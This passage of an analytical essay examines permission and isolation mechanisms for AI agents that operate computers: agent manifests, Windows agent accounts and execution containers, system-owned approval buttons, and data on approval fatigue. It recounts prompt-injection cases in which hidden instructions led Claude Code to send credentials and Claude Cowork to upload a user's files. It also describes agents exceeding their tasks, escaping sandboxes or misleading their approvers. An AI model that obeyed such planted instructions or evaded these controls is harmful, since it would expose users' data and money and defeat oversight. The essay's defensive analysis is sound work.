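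Developers and agents would also have to agree on what the verbs mean. The bank's manifest forbids clicking "Confirm", but an agent might press the Enter key or submit the button's form instead. A vocabulary of clicks and keystrokes will always have such gaps, so a verb such as "send_payment" would be safer. Marro and colleagues let agents ignore optional fields they don't recognise, so that the format can grow without breaking older agents. But if a bank adds a condition called "max_amount", an older agent might ignore the limit and make the payment. It would be safer for agents to refuse any action whose conditions they don't understand.

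Most elements will have no label, and Marro and colleagues don't give a default for them. Letting agents use unlabelled elements would give them access to any button a developer forgot to label, but blocking these elements would stop agents from working with any program written before the standard. One compromise would be to block agents from unlabelled elements only in programs that have a manifest, since their developers have at least thought about agents. Older programs would work as they do now, but this would leave an old banking program unprotected.

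The system must also reject forged labels. On the web, a browser knows which site a manifest came from. On a desktop, the manifest could be part of the program's signed files, as the UIAccess declaration is on Windows, so that other software couldn't change it unnoticed. The signature would show who wrote a label, but a dishonest program could still describe a button as "prepare a draft" when the button sends the money. A label should therefore only be able to narrow the permissions that the person has given an agent.

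Finally, the program that enforces the permissions has to be outside the agent. In Marro and colleagues' design, the driver is separate from the model but part of the agent's software, and the agent's developer can switch the check off. An operating system could do the checking itself, as Android does for its label. Before delivering a click at a position on the screen, it would have to identify the element there. It would also have to identify which programs were agents, or it would block the customer's own click on "Confirm".

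### Labels against rivals and users

Stronger enforcement would give more power to whoever writes the labels. A shop could forbid agents to read its prices, which would stop them from comparing it with other shops. In the paper's examples the rules apply to all agents alike, so the shop couldn't single out a competitor by name. But its own assistant could avoid a ban on all agents by running on the shop's servers and never consulting the file. Marro and colleagues discuss sites that might use the file to manipulate agents, but not to shut out competitors. They say the file suits sites that earn money from information or services better than sites that depend on advertising.

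Amazon's dispute with Perplexity shows how hard it can be to tell whether a company blocks agents for protection or to limit competition, since both could be true. Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* reports that Amazon accuses Perplexity of disguising the agent in its Comet browser as Chrome. Amazon also says the agent creates security risks. Perplexity replied that Amazon objects because agents "don't have eyeballs to see the pervasive advertising" on its site, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*.

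When the appeals court lifted the ban on Comet's shopping agent, it wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). The court left its decision in place on 10 September 2026, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The ruling doesn't settle whether an agent should follow a site's manifest against its user's wishes. But if an operating system enforced every label, Amazon could block the agent, as it tried to do in court, by adding one line to a file.

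An operating system could avoid this by giving some labels more weight than others. A bank has a strong claim to control how agents press "Confirm", because it may have to answer for a mistaken payment. A shop has a much weaker claim to stop a customer's agent from reading a price that the customer can already see, so the system could let the customer override that label. If agents overloaded the shop's servers, a limit on the number of requests would address that without preventing price comparisons.

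Even the bank's ban on agents pressing "Confirm" would be too strict for disabled customers who depend on an agent for the whole payment. For them, the bank could let the agent press the button once the customer has approved the amount and the recipient, just as it already requires approval before an agent adds a payee.

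## Windows: separate accounts and containers for agents

Unlike a website, which can only publish rules for agents, Windows can enforce them, because every program on the computer must go through it to get files and network connections. But to treat an agent differently from the person it works for, Windows first needs a way to distinguish the two. Since October 2025 Microsoft has been building two ways to do this. An *agent account* is a user account for an agent, separate from that of the person it serves. A *container* is a closed-off environment in which a program can reach only what a policy allows.

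Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (16 October 2025) sets out security principles for agents. An agent should have its own account and start with few permissions, and the user should be able to grant more and revoke them. It must also carry a digital signature from a trusted source, so that Windows can block an agent found to be malicious. Copilot Actions, which clicks, types and scrolls in a user's apps, was the first agent to work this way.

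### How an agent account works

Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), a support guide for people who test early versions of Windows, describes the arrangement in enough detail to follow the invoice through it:

1. An administrator turns on a setting called "Experimental agentic features". It is off by default, and turning it on affects everyone who uses the computer.
2. Windows creates a standard account for the agent, meaning one without administrator rights. Each agent gets its own.
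3. Windows opens a separate session for that account, with its own desktop. Microsoft calls this the *agent workspace*. Programs that the agent starts there run under the agent's account, while the person carries on working on their own desktop.
4. The agent asks to open the invoice. Windows compares the file's access control list with the access token, as it always does, but the token now names the agent's account. The agent gets the file only if the list admits that account or one of its groups.
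5. Because the request came from the agent's account, Windows can attribute it to the agent.

The last step is less complete than the others. One of Microsoft's principles is that agents should log their activities and Windows should be able to verify them with a tamper-evident audit log, but this isn't on the guide's list of what the setting turns on.

Most of these mechanisms are old, and this was noticeable in the preview. People who tried to shut down the computer while Copilot was working could get the warning "Someone else is still using this PC", because Windows treated Copilot as a second signed-in user.

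The separate session also helps because Windows labels synthetic clicks poorly. The agent clicks on its own desktop, so its input doesn't reach the bank app that the person has open on theirs.

### Six folders

The invoice is in the person's Documents folder, which the first preview protected poorly. With the setting on, an agent that needed files from the person's profile got read and write access to six folders: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. The person could remove this access only by turning off the whole feature.

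So the agent had its own identity but still held most of the important authority it had inherited. It could open the invoice, but it could also open, change or delete the tax returns and employment contract next to it.

In a later preview build, Windows began asking the user before an agent gets into the folders. Each agent also has a settings page with three choices: always allow, ask every time, or never allow. This is an improvement, but the choice applies to all six folders together, so a user can't share the invoice and withhold the tax returns.

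Microsoft notes that people can share files with an agent account just as they would with a relative or colleague who uses the same computer. The person could instead choose "never allow", put the invoice in a new folder and share only that folder with the agent. This comes very close to least privilege for files, but it requires some knowledge of Windows permissions, while "always allow" takes one click.

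By default, the agent can also use every app available to all users of the computer and read any folder that all signed-in users can read. Microsoft suggests installing an app only for particular users to keep agents from using it. The same guide sets the standard that an agent's privileges should be "granular, specific and time bound". Access to the six folders meets none of those conditions, though Microsoft says it is adding stricter rules in phases.

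### What a separate account settles

On the computer itself, giving each agent its own account largely solves the problem of telling who did what. Windows can distinguish agents from people, and from one another, without inspecting clicks or guessing from their timing. If Windows recorded a change to a file, a person can find out whether they or the agent made it.

Whoever sets the rules still decides what the agent may do. Suppose a line hidden in the invoice causes the agent to copy three bank statements from Documents and send them to an attacker. If the user chose "always allow", Windows will let the agent open the statements. The record will correctly identify the agent, but it won't prevent the theft.

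Microsoft lets the person take over from the agent in the workspace. If they then press a button in a program running under the agent's account, Windows may well attribute the person's decision to the agent, unless it also records the handover. Android has a similar problem when an owner takes over a virtual touchscreen.

The attribution also works only on the computer itself. A customer's sign-in to a bank's website, for example, doesn't include the Windows account name.

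### Four kinds of container

A separate account and desktop is more than an agent needs if it only runs a short script. On 2 June 2026, Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) introduced a more flexible system, Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC). Developers describe what an agent may use, and MXC selects the Windows features that enforce those limits. Microsoft made MXC generally available on 7 October 2026.

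Microsoft's release announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, gives the example of a coding agent updating a website. The agent needs to change the site's files and may need to read the live server's configuration. It might decide that changing that configuration is the quickest way to finish, and break the site. MXC should block the change even if it seems reasonable to the agent because, as Microsoft puts it, an agent "cannot be its own security authority".

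A *process container* is the lightest kind. It restricts the files and network addresses that a running program can reach, but the program stays in the person's session and so shares their desktop and clipboard unless something else prevents it. Microsoft's code repository for MXC lists separate policy settings for the clipboard, the display and access to windows. GitHub's Copilot command-line tool adopted process containers early and uses them to run the code that its model writes.

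In a *session container*, as in the agent workspace, the agent gets its own Windows account and session, so its desktop, clipboard, windows and input devices are separate from the person's. Microsoft says this reduces the risk that an agent will imitate the person's windows, inject clicks into them or pick up data from them. File access rules apply to the agent's account.

*Linux containers* run through the Windows Subsystem for Linux (WSL), which lets Linux programs run on a Windows computer. They suit agents that use Linux tools. Help Net Security's *WSL containers are generally available on Windows* (2026) reports that administrators can turn these containers off or limit where developers download them from. Microsoft's security software can also trace a container's file, process and network activity back to the Windows computer it ran on.

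A *micro virtual machine* isolates an agent the most of these options. It is a small simulated computer with its own operating system, kept separate from the real computer by the processor's virtualization features. Process and session containers both rely on the shared Windows kernel, so a flaw in the kernel could let an agent escape. Microsoft cites research showing that language models are getting better at escaping from sandboxes as its reason for adding micro virtual machines.

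### Can an agent click inside a session container?

An agent that operates apps through the screen needs a desktop. In June, Microsoft said the first release of session containers would support only non-interactive sessions, so an agent that has to look at a bank's app and click in it could not use that release.

Press reports describe the October release as more capable. The French technology site Clubic writes that session containers have a separate graphical environment where agents can interact with apps. The Italian site IlSoftware.it recommends them for agents that have to use a graphical interface. Microsoft probably added desktops between June and October, since the two accounts agree and the company had planned further features. But neither site reports having tried this, so a developer who needs a desktop should test it before building on it.

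### A policy for the invoice

Developers write MXC policies in JSON, the format that permission manifests for websites also use. This one follows the field names in the June preview's sample code:

```json
{
  "version": "0.6.0-alpha",
  "filesystem": {
    "readonlyPaths": ["C:\\AgentTasks\\Invoice"],
    "readwritePaths": ["C:\\AgentTasks\\Draft"]
  },
  "network": { "allowOutbound": false },
  "timeoutMs": 300000
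}
```

The person, or a program acting for them, first copies the invoice into the "Invoice" folder. The agent can read it there and write the supplier's name, account number and amount to a file in "Draft". It has no network connection and a five-minute time limit. The agent can't reach the tax returns because the policy doesn't mention their folder. A working policy would be a little longer, since the agent also needs to read the folders where its tools are installed.

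With this policy the agent can prepare the payment details but can't pay. To let it use the bank's website, the developer has to open the network. The October release lets developers name the destinations an agent may contact, so the policy could admit the bank's address and nothing else. That is still far from what the person asked for:

| What the person wants | Can the policy express it? |
|---|---|
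| Read this invoice | Yes, by listing its folder |
| Stay out of the tax returns | Yes, by not listing theirs |
| Contact only the bank | Yes, by naming the bank's address |
| Prepare a payment without sending it | No, because both happen at the same address |
| Pay 240 euros to this supplier | No, because the policy covers files and addresses, not amounts or payees |
| Pay it once | No, because five minutes is long enough to pay twice |

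"Only this payment" is a rule about an *effect*, the lasting change an action makes. Windows can allow or block an encrypted connection to the bank, but it can't detect whether the agent is using it to draft a payment, read last year's transactions or set up a standing order.

Even some of the rules that the policy can express were unreliable at first. According to the repository's notes on the June preview, MXC on Windows could not yet block outbound connections or filter them by host, so developers couldn't rely on the network line in the policy above. A policy on Windows also couldn't deny particular paths, so developers couldn't write a rule that allowed access to everything in Documents except the tax returns. Microsoft warned that nobody should yet treat any MXC profile as a security boundary. It also said that some of the policies its software generated were too permissive, and promised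 to fix them before wider release.

### Learning what an agent needs

The developer has to know in advance which folders and addresses the agent will use. If the list is too short, the agent gets stuck, perhaps because the program that reads PDF files can't find its fonts. MXC has three modes to help with this, according to Clubic:

- *Enforcement* blocks whatever the policy doesn't allow.
- *Learning* blocks the same things and also writes each refused attempt to a report.
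- *Permissive* lets the attempts through and records them. Other Windows protections, such as the ordinary permission check, still apply.

Only process containers on Windows produce these reports.

Learning mode is the safer of the two recording modes, but it can be slow. If the agent stops at the first refusal, the report won't show what it would have needed next, and the developer has to add one permission and run it again. Permissive mode lets the agent finish, so one run may reveal everything it used. But the agent can do real harm during that run, so the developer should use made-up invoices. IlSoftware.it similarly advises trying Copilot's sandbox with a test folder that holds nothing confidential.

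The reports show what an agent tried to do, which may include things it shouldn't be allowed to do. For example, the agent might open last year's invoices to check that the supplier's account number hasn't changed. This is sensible and might catch a fraud, but somebody still has to decide whether to allow it. If a planted instruction in a test invoice leads the agent to open the bank statements, the report will list them among the files it used, and a developer in a hurry might add them to the policy.

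Ordinary programs mostly need the same files each time, so a record of past runs is a good guide to future ones. An agent chooses its steps afresh on each run, so its needs can change. It could pay ten invoices and then fail on the eleventh because that one arrives as a photograph and needs a tool the policy doesn't allow. Developers tired of such failures will be tempted to widen the policy until the failures stop.

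### What stays outside the container

MXC contains an agent only if the app's developer has built in support for it. Clubic lists GitHub Copilot, OpenAI's Codex, OpenClaw, Replit, LM Studio and Unsloth AI among the products that already support it, and Anthropic's Claude Code, Manus, Perplexity and Raycast among those that will follow. An agent without MXC still starts with a copy of the person's token.

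An agent that supports MXC may run only partly inside a container. *Microsoft Execution Containers* says developers can contain the code a model writes, its plugins, its tools, the harness (the program that runs the model and carries out its commands) or all of these. In the coding example in Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows*, the agent runs in the person's session, and its tool calls and code "can run" in containers.

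This choice matters a great deal in the invoice example. If a developer contains only the scripts that the model writes, a script that tries to open the tax returns will fail. But if the harness has a built-in function for reading files, the model can use it to open the same file with the person's rights. Microsoft's page also mentions Sai, an agent from Simular that uses MXC to keep its shell commands inside an approved folder. This helps protect against destructive commands, but it doesn't restrict the agent's clicks in an open app.

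Connectors raise the same problem. Windows has its own register of connectors, which are local MCP servers. In the agent workspace, it keeps these connectors in a container by default and asks for the person's permission before agents use them. Microsoft (2025) also describes a layer between apps and these servers that handles consent and auditing. A connector that passes requests on to an online service is harder to control, because the container can block the connection but can't control what the service does with a request once it gets through.

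When an agent runs in the person's session, Windows can partly solve attribution by tagging the agent's processes and their tokens. But when a tagged agent clicks "Pay" in a bank's app, the app sends the payment under its own token. Unless Windows passes the tag along with the click, the payment will look like one the person made.

### The same job on Linux and macOS

A Linux administrator can manually create an account for an agent, called, say, invoice-agent, let it read one file, and start the agent under it. The kernel then checks that account's user ID, and any file the agent creates belongs to invoice-agent. This takes little work and uses only familiar Linux features. On its own, it doesn't restrict the agent's network access, and the agent can still read any file open to all users. Alpert observed that most people do everything under one account, so few are likely to set this up.

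A sandbox works the other way round. The agent keeps the person's account, and the system takes away most of what the account could reach. MXC's process containers rely on a different sandbox on each system, IlSoftware.it explains:

- Bubblewrap, on Linux, starts a program with a view of the disk that contains only the chosen folders. The program can't open the tax returns because, from where it stands, they don't exist.
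- Seatbelt, on macOS, checks what a program tries to do against a list of rules.
- AppContainer, on Windows, adds an identity for the container to the program's token. Windows then opens a file only if its access control list admits both the person and the container.

On Linux and macOS, the files that a sandboxed agent creates normally still belong to the person. The sandbox limits what the agent can do but leaves little record of whether the agent or the person acted. A separate account makes the agent's actions identifiable, but does little to limit them until somebody sets the account's permissions. Session containers are attractive because they can both limit the agent and identify its actions.

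One policy format for three systems saves developers a lot of work, but they may wrongly assume that a policy works the same way on each. In the June preview, macOS didn't support the policy's proxy setting and Windows didn't support denied paths, so a policy tested on one system could have given weaker protection on another.

### What companies can control

When an agent's developer writes its MXC policy, the agent can't change the policy, but the developer can make it as loose as they like. The permission manifest for websites has the same weakness, because the developer could switch off the driver's check. A company whose employees use the agent may want stricter limits than the developer sets.

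Microsoft plans to provide these controls through products that companies already use to manage computers and accounts: Intune for devices, Entra for identities, and Agent 365 for keeping track of agents. In June, Microsoft wrote that companies could use Intune to require MXC isolation, with rules about files, and that Windows would attribute everything in a session container to a local or Entra identity. Several of these controls were still not available when Microsoft made its October announcements. Intune policies for process containers will arrive "soon", according to Millward (2026), in *Microsoft’s AI-Powered Windows Strategy*. *Microsoft Execution Containers* also uses "soon" for Entra's help in distinguishing agents from users and for Agent 365's control over containers.

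| Feature | State in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Agent accounts and agent workspace | Experimental |
| MXC process containers | Generally available |
| MXC session containers | Released, but they need a slightly newer version of Windows 11 than process containers do |
| Linux containers through WSL | Generally available, with Intune controls |
| Micro virtual machines | Experimental |
| Intune policies for process containers | Announced |
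| Entra distinguishing agents from users | Announced |
| Agent 365 managing MXC containers | Announced |
| Windows 365 for Agents | Generally available since June or earlier |

The Entra feature may be the most useful of those announced. If a company suspects that an invoice has misled an employee's agent, it could restrict the agent while the employee keeps working. If the two shared one identity, the company would have to lock out the employee as well.

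Windows 365 for Agents separates the agent from its user most completely, by running the agent on another computer. Microsoft's *Windows 365 for Agents documentation* describes on-demand "Cloud PCs", Windows computers in Microsoft's data centres, each with a managed identity. If an attacker takes control of the agent, the company can delete the Cloud PC. The employee's files are on a different machine, so the agent has only those that someone has made available to it. This setup suits a company that processes thousands of invoices, but it is excessive for one person with one bill.

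### An agent that needs the person's logged-in apps

When Microsoft introduced Copilot Actions, it said the agent could use "what you already have on your PC, like your apps and data". Giving the agent a separate account makes that harder. If the agent opens a banking app in its workspace, it will probably see a login screen, even if the app is installed for all users and the person has already signed in under their own account. This is because apps usually store sign-ins in a part of the person's profile outside the six shared folders. The same applies to browsers, which keep sign-in cookies in the person's profile.

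The person could sign in to the bank again on the agent's desktop. The agent could then make the payment, but it could also do anything else the bank lets this customer do. Windows would record that the agent was at work, but the bank would attribute the agent's actions to the customer. The separate account would still protect the tax returns, but it wouldn't protect the money unless the bank or Windows also required an approval that the agent couldn't give.

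The agent could instead run inside a process container in the person's session, where the bank's app is already open. But programs in an AppContainer normally run at the low integrity level, and Windows stops them from sending clicks to ordinary apps. To let the agent press buttons in the bank's app, a developer would have to leave the code that does the clicking outside the container. That code would then have the same access the Doubao assistant had on the phone.

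Neither arrangement gives the agent the narrow authority the task needs. The bank could supply it by giving the agent its own sign-in that can draft payments but not send them, much as a business might let a bookkeeper prepare transfers for the owner to release. Windows could then keep that sign-in in the agent's account, separate from the person's account, which would hold the sign-in that can send payments. An agent misled by a fraudulent invoice could do no more at the bank than leave a bad draft for the person to find.

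## Approval controls that only a person can operate

If a bank gives an agent a sign-in that can only draft payments, the customer still has to release the draft. The system then only has to recognise the person when they press "Pay", instead of recognising every click the agent makes.

To ensure that only a person can give approval, the operating system needs a *trusted path*, a channel between the person and the system that other software can neither imitate nor operate. Otherwise, an agent could imitate the channel to show the person a false payment, or operate it to approve a real one.

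### A button that belongs to the system

Roesner, Kohno and colleagues, in *User-Driven Access Control* (2012), worked out how to put such a control inside an ordinary app. They disliked the two usual ways of granting permissions. A list that people accept at installation gives an app the camera for good, and people learn to click prompts away without reading them. But people already press a camera button when they want a photo, so the system could treat that press as the permission. For this to be safe, the button has to belong to the system:

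1. The app asks the system to place a camera button in its window. The button belongs to a trusted program that alone controls the camera.
2. The system draws the button. The app can choose from a few colours and sizes but can't paint over it.
3. The system activates the button only after it has been fully visible in the same place for at least 200 milliseconds, and deactivates it if something covers it. Otherwise an app could slide the button under a finger that was about to tap something else.
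4. The person presses the button. The system delivers only input from physical devices, so the trusted program knows that the press is real.
5. The trusted program takes one photo and hands it to the app. The app never controls the camera, so it can't save the permission for later.

An app can draw a fake camera button, but pressing it grants nothing.

The design also covers files. The app shows a "Choose" button, the person picks a file from a list that the app can't see, and the app receives only that file. An agent that got the invoice this way would never have access to the tax returns. Apps can also offer buttons for their own sensitive functions. For example, a bank could let other software display a "Pay" button that would work only when a person pressed it.

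### The prototype and its evaluation

Roesner and colleagues built a prototype by adding about 2,500 lines of code to ServiceOS, a research operating system. Adapting Microsoft Word to use the new buttons took only about 145 lines.

They then reviewed known security flaws in Chrome and Firefox that involved access to things such as the user's files and clipboard. They judged that the design would eliminate 36 of 44 in Chrome (82%) and 25 of 26 in Firefox (96%). They based these figures on an analysis of the design, not on attacks against the prototype.

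They also examined 100 popular Android apps and concluded that 95 could work without permanent access to the camera, location, messages and similar resources. Most of the accesses they saw came directly after something the user did.

Two online surveys, with 139 and 186 participants, suggest that the design matches what people expect. For example, over 40% of the first group wrongly believed that apps could read the clipboard only when the user pasted something. The first survey also tested a rival design in which the app draws the button and the system only adds a trustworthy label to the cursor. When the button's text contradicted the label, participants followed the button's false text in 87% of trials. Most said they hadn't noticed the label. This is good evidence that the system should draw the whole button.

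### What changes when an agent can click

Roesner and colleagues assumed that no app could generate input for another. Agents that operate the screen break that assumption.

| Guarantee | When an agent can operate the screen |
|---|---|
| The app can't disguise the button | Holds, as long as the system controls the display |
| The person has time to see the button | Holds, but an agent can also wait 200 milliseconds and click |
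| The press came from a person | Fails, unless the system rejects software-generated input to this button |
| One press grants one use | Holds, but an agent that can press once can press again |

The system could restore the third guarantee by accepting only physical input for these buttons. Windows, for example, already flags injected clicks. But that would keep people who use voice control from pressing them, and it wouldn't stop an agent like Bigham's HIDAgent, which sends its input through a real keyboard and mouse connection.

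Approval controls work without prompts because the person is already using the app and their normal actions show what they want. But a person who has delegated the job to an agent may be doing something else, so a request to press "Pay" interrupts them much as a prompt would. Onarlioglu, Robertson and Kirda developed input-driven access control for traditional desktop systems in *Overhaul* (2016), but any design that infers permission from a person's input has less evidence of what the person wants when an agent does the work.

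In the invoice example, the person still has two natural decisions to make, choosing the invoice at the start and releasing the payment at the end. They could make both with a system-owned button.

### The secure desktop in Windows

Windows has long had a trusted path for granting administrator rights. When a program requests them, Windows by default dims the screen and switches to a *secure desktop*, separate from the one where the person's programs run. Windows shows the program's name there, and the person approves the request by clicking "Yes" or entering an administrator's password. An agent on the ordinary desktop can't draw or click on the secure desktop.

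An administrator can weaken this protection by changing a setting so that the prompt appears among the other windows. An agent on a second computer might also reach the prompt through a remote-desktop connection or a keyboard cable.

It is harder to stop a malicious program from imitating the prompt. The program can dim the screen and draw a convincing copy. Clicking "Yes" on the copy grants nothing, but if the copy asks for a password, the program can steal it. Windows can therefore require people to press Ctrl+Alt+Delete first, which ordinary programs can't intercept. Roesner and colleagues suggest a similar key combination for opening a panel where people can review and withdraw permissions.

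Even a genuine prompt shows the user little about what the program will do with its new rights. Paying the invoice through a bank's app doesn't trigger the prompt, because it doesn't require administrator rights.

### Not-a-Bot: evidence of a recent keystroke

*Not-a-Bot* (Gummadi et al., 2009) describes a system meant to recognise people without asking them anything. Its purpose was to stop spam and fraudulent clicks from infected computers, so it was designed to work even if an attacker controlled the whole operating system.

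One solution is a small program called an *attester*, which runs outside the operating system and reads the keyboard and mouse directly. A security chip checks at startup that the attester is genuine. Before sending a message, a mail program requests a certificate from the attester, which issues one only if somebody has used the keyboard or mouse very recently, within about a second for e-mail. The certificate covers the whole message, including the recipient, so nobody can reuse it for a different message. A click that an agent generates inside the operating system doesn't count, because it never passes through the physical devices.

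Gummadi and colleagues simulated the system using a month of keyboard and mouse records from 328 Intel employees, along with records of spam and other attacks. They estimated that it would cut the spam getting past a filter by more than 92% without blocking legitimate mail. Because the simulations used recorded data, they don't show how the system would perform in everyday use.

Its main weakness is that malicious software can "harvest" real activity by waiting until the person types anything and then requesting a certificate for its own message. The attester limits this to about one message a second, which badly hurts a spammer who wants to send tens of thousands. But an agent needs only one certificate to make a wrong payment. If the person is writing a letter while the agent works, the agent could use that typing to get a certificate for a transfer the person knows nothing about.

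Gummadi and colleagues considered a stricter version that compared recent keystrokes with the content of the message, but dropped it as too complex. It would also suit payments poorly, because the person would have to type the amount and account number, which is most of the work the agent was meant to do.

They also considered letting the attester take over the screen, keyboard and mouse to ask the person directly. They thought this would give the most reliable answer, but rejected it because people had found Windows Vista's elevation prompts annoying and because tired users click "OK" regardless. These are good reasons not to ask about every e-mail, but weaker reasons not to ask about payments, which most people make far less often.

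### Fingerprints and security keys

An agent can imitate a mouse click perfectly, but it can't put a finger on a fingerprint reader or touch a security key. A fingerprint reader compares a finger with a stored record, and if they match, the device can release a cryptographic key that signs the request. A security key is a small device that signs a website's request after someone touches it.

A fingerprint shows that an enrolled person was present, while a simple touch shows only that somebody was. A PIN is weaker evidence of a person's presence, because an agent that has learned it can type it.

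The bank also has to check at the right time. If it checks a fingerprint at sign-in and then leaves the session open for ten minutes, an agent can make payments during that time. A fresh check for each payment prevents this, provided that the signature covers the amount and the recipient so that nobody can reuse it for another payment.

Most security keys have no screen, however, so the person has to trust the computer's display to show what a touch will approve. If an agent has just started a payment when the person expects to sign in to their e-mail, touching the key may approve the payment instead.

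Disabled people also need to be able to use these controls. The system's own screen reader could read the payment aloud, and someone who can't use a fingerprint reader could confirm with their face or a large physical switch. Even if an agent does all of a person's clicking, the person has to confirm the payment themselves, because otherwise the check would no longer show that they were involved.

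### Presence, approval and understanding

Someone typing a letter is at the computer but hasn't approved the payment that an agent is making in another window. Even someone who approves the payment by pressing "Pay" may have read only the agent's summary, "240 euros to your supplier, as requested", while the payment form contains a fraudster's account number.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a case in which a person gave an agent an instruction without understanding it. In a security exercise in February 2026, a researcher e-mailed an employee a prompt and asked them to run it in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The prompt looked routine but included a step telling Claude to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. The employee ran it, and when the company repeated the prompt 25 times, Claude sent the credentials 24 times. A fingerprint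 check at the start would have confirmed that the employee was present and wanted to run the prompt, but it would not have stopped Claude from sending the credentials.

An agent's explanations can mislead whoever approves its actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier, an AI model that approves or blocks an agent's actions in place of a person. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. A screen that asks a person to approve a payment should leave out the agent's explanations for the same reason.

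### What the system should show before the payment

The confirmation screen should therefore show the payment that the bank is about to make, without any text written by the agent. For the invoice, it would need at least these details:

| On the screen | Source | Problem it may reveal |
|---|---|---|
| 240.00 euros | The draft held by the bank | The agent misread a decimal point |
| The recipient's full account number and registered name | The draft and the recipient's bank | A planted instruction changed the recipient |
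| "You have never paid this account before" | The customer's payment history | A fraudster replaced the account number on the invoice |
| One payment, today | The draft held by the bank | The agent set up a standing order |
| The name of the agent that prepared it | The operating system | The person never asked an agent to pay |

The bank and the operating system would have to cooperate:

1. The agent finishes the draft. The bank locks it and sends the details to the operating system.
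2. The operating system displays them on a screen that the agent can't cover, change or click.
3. The person checks the details and confirms with a fingerprint or security key.
4. The device signs the details that were on the screen.
5. The bank makes the payment only if the signed details match the draft. Any change means that the person has to confirm again.

Parts of such approval controls already exist. European payment rules, for instance, require banks to show customers the amount and payee of an online payment and to tie the approval to both.

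The warning about a new account matters most, because a doctored invoice would show the same amount and account number as the screen, and a person comparing the two would find nothing wrong. The warning gives them a reason to phone the supplier. It helps less with a new supplier, whose account is always unfamiliar.

### How often people approve

Approval controls depend on people reading what they approve. The best recent evidence on whether they do comes from companies that make coding agents, but these companies are reporting their own figures and also sell features that reduce the number of approval prompts.

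Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic earlier reported 93%. Careful users would also approve nearly every prompt if nearly every command were harmless, so neither figure proves that users are careless.

The company reports a more worrying experiment alongside the 97% figure. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

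The testers were working in a test environment, and some might have been more careful with their own projects or money at stake. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing prompts with the classifier. But even if the experiment exaggerates the problem, the result is bad enough that nobody should count on people to catch a dangerous command in a long series of prompts.

Many users avoid approval prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have used the mode that skips them or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts switched off. Alpert doesn't want agents controlling her laptop, but admits she usually approves a command when an agent asks.

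Anthropic found that experienced users of Claude Code approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt the agent more often while it works. This may be a sensible way to supervise programming, since a developer can often undo a bad edit. It is much riskier for payments, because the money may be gone before the person interrupts.

### What sandboxing does to the number of prompts

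A sandboxed agent has to ask for permission only when it needs something outside its limits. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland, 2026) reports that sandboxed agents in the coding tool Cursor stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. About a third of requests on supported platforms ran in Cursor's sandbox.

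The two figures aren't directly comparable, because one counts prompts and the other measures how often agents stop. Neither company reports whether people read the remaining prompts more carefully.

Those prompts also tend to concern riskier actions. In Cursor, most are requests for internet access. As with Windows containers, a person who approves a connection to the bank's address also allows any payment sent over that connection.

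Anthropic ran into this problem with Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. The sandbox allowed connections to Anthropic's servers, which the product needs. An attacker's file in a user's workspace contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and used the allowed connection to upload the user's files to that account. Anthropic has since made the sandbox reject requests that carry any key other than the user's.

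### Fewer, better-chosen prompts

People might read prompts if there were fewer of them and each one mattered. In *How to Ask for Permission* (2012), Felt, Egelman and colleagues proposed guidelines for choosing how a phone should grant each permission. Their preliminary evaluation suggested that the guidelines would reduce the number of warnings and make people less likely to click through them out of habit.

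Claude Code's figures give the idea some support. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, so people evidently read some requests. But users can often reject a plan without noticing any danger in it, since a developer may prefer another solution.

The experiment with paid testers suggests that reducing the number of prompts isn't enough. Early in a session, before much fatigue had built up, testers still approved about five out of six dangerous commands. The prompts also have to be easier to judge. Even a programmer can find a shell command hard to interpret, and Anthropic concluded that it couldn't expect office workers to judge one. People need no technical knowledge to judge a prompt such as "Pay 240 euros to an account you have never paid before."

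Automatic checks could remove more of the routine prompts, but they make mistakes too. In Anthropic's earlier test, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the missed cases, it detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. It could make the same mistake if someone told an agent to "deal with this invoice" but only wanted it filed. Anthropic doesn't recommend the classifier as a substitute for careful human review when the stakes are high.

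For a single invoice, the best arrangement is probably to let the person choose the file, let the agent work without interruption inside a sandbox, and ask for one confirmation before payment. This works less well for a small business that pays forty invoices a month. Confirming each payment separately would bring back the fatigue, while confirming the whole list at once would make it easy to miss a changed account number.

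## CSAgent: permissions that depend on task and context

A business that pays forty invoices a month could manage with fewer confirmations if its computer could check which payments matched the owner's request. This would require permissions that depend on the task, which are hard to write. To apply least privilege, somebody must know what a task requires, but an agent chooses its steps while it works, so neither the owner nor the agent's developer can list them all beforehand.

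Sharma and Shah (2026) write in *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* that existing systems are designed for principals whose intentions are stable. A backup program does the same job every night, so an administrator can work out once what it needs. But an agent may pay an invoice in the morning and sort holiday photos in the afternoon under the same account.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), most of them at Tencent, describe the mismatch in *AgenticOS*. A person authorizes "task intent", here paying one invoice, while an operating system exposes "resource primitives", which are general operations such as opening a file, connecting to a server or starting a program. Each operation is harmless on its own, but a program that can use all of them can do almost anything.

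Rules about files and network addresses therefore fit the invoice badly:

| Rule | Where it is too broad | Where it is too narrow |
|---|---|---|
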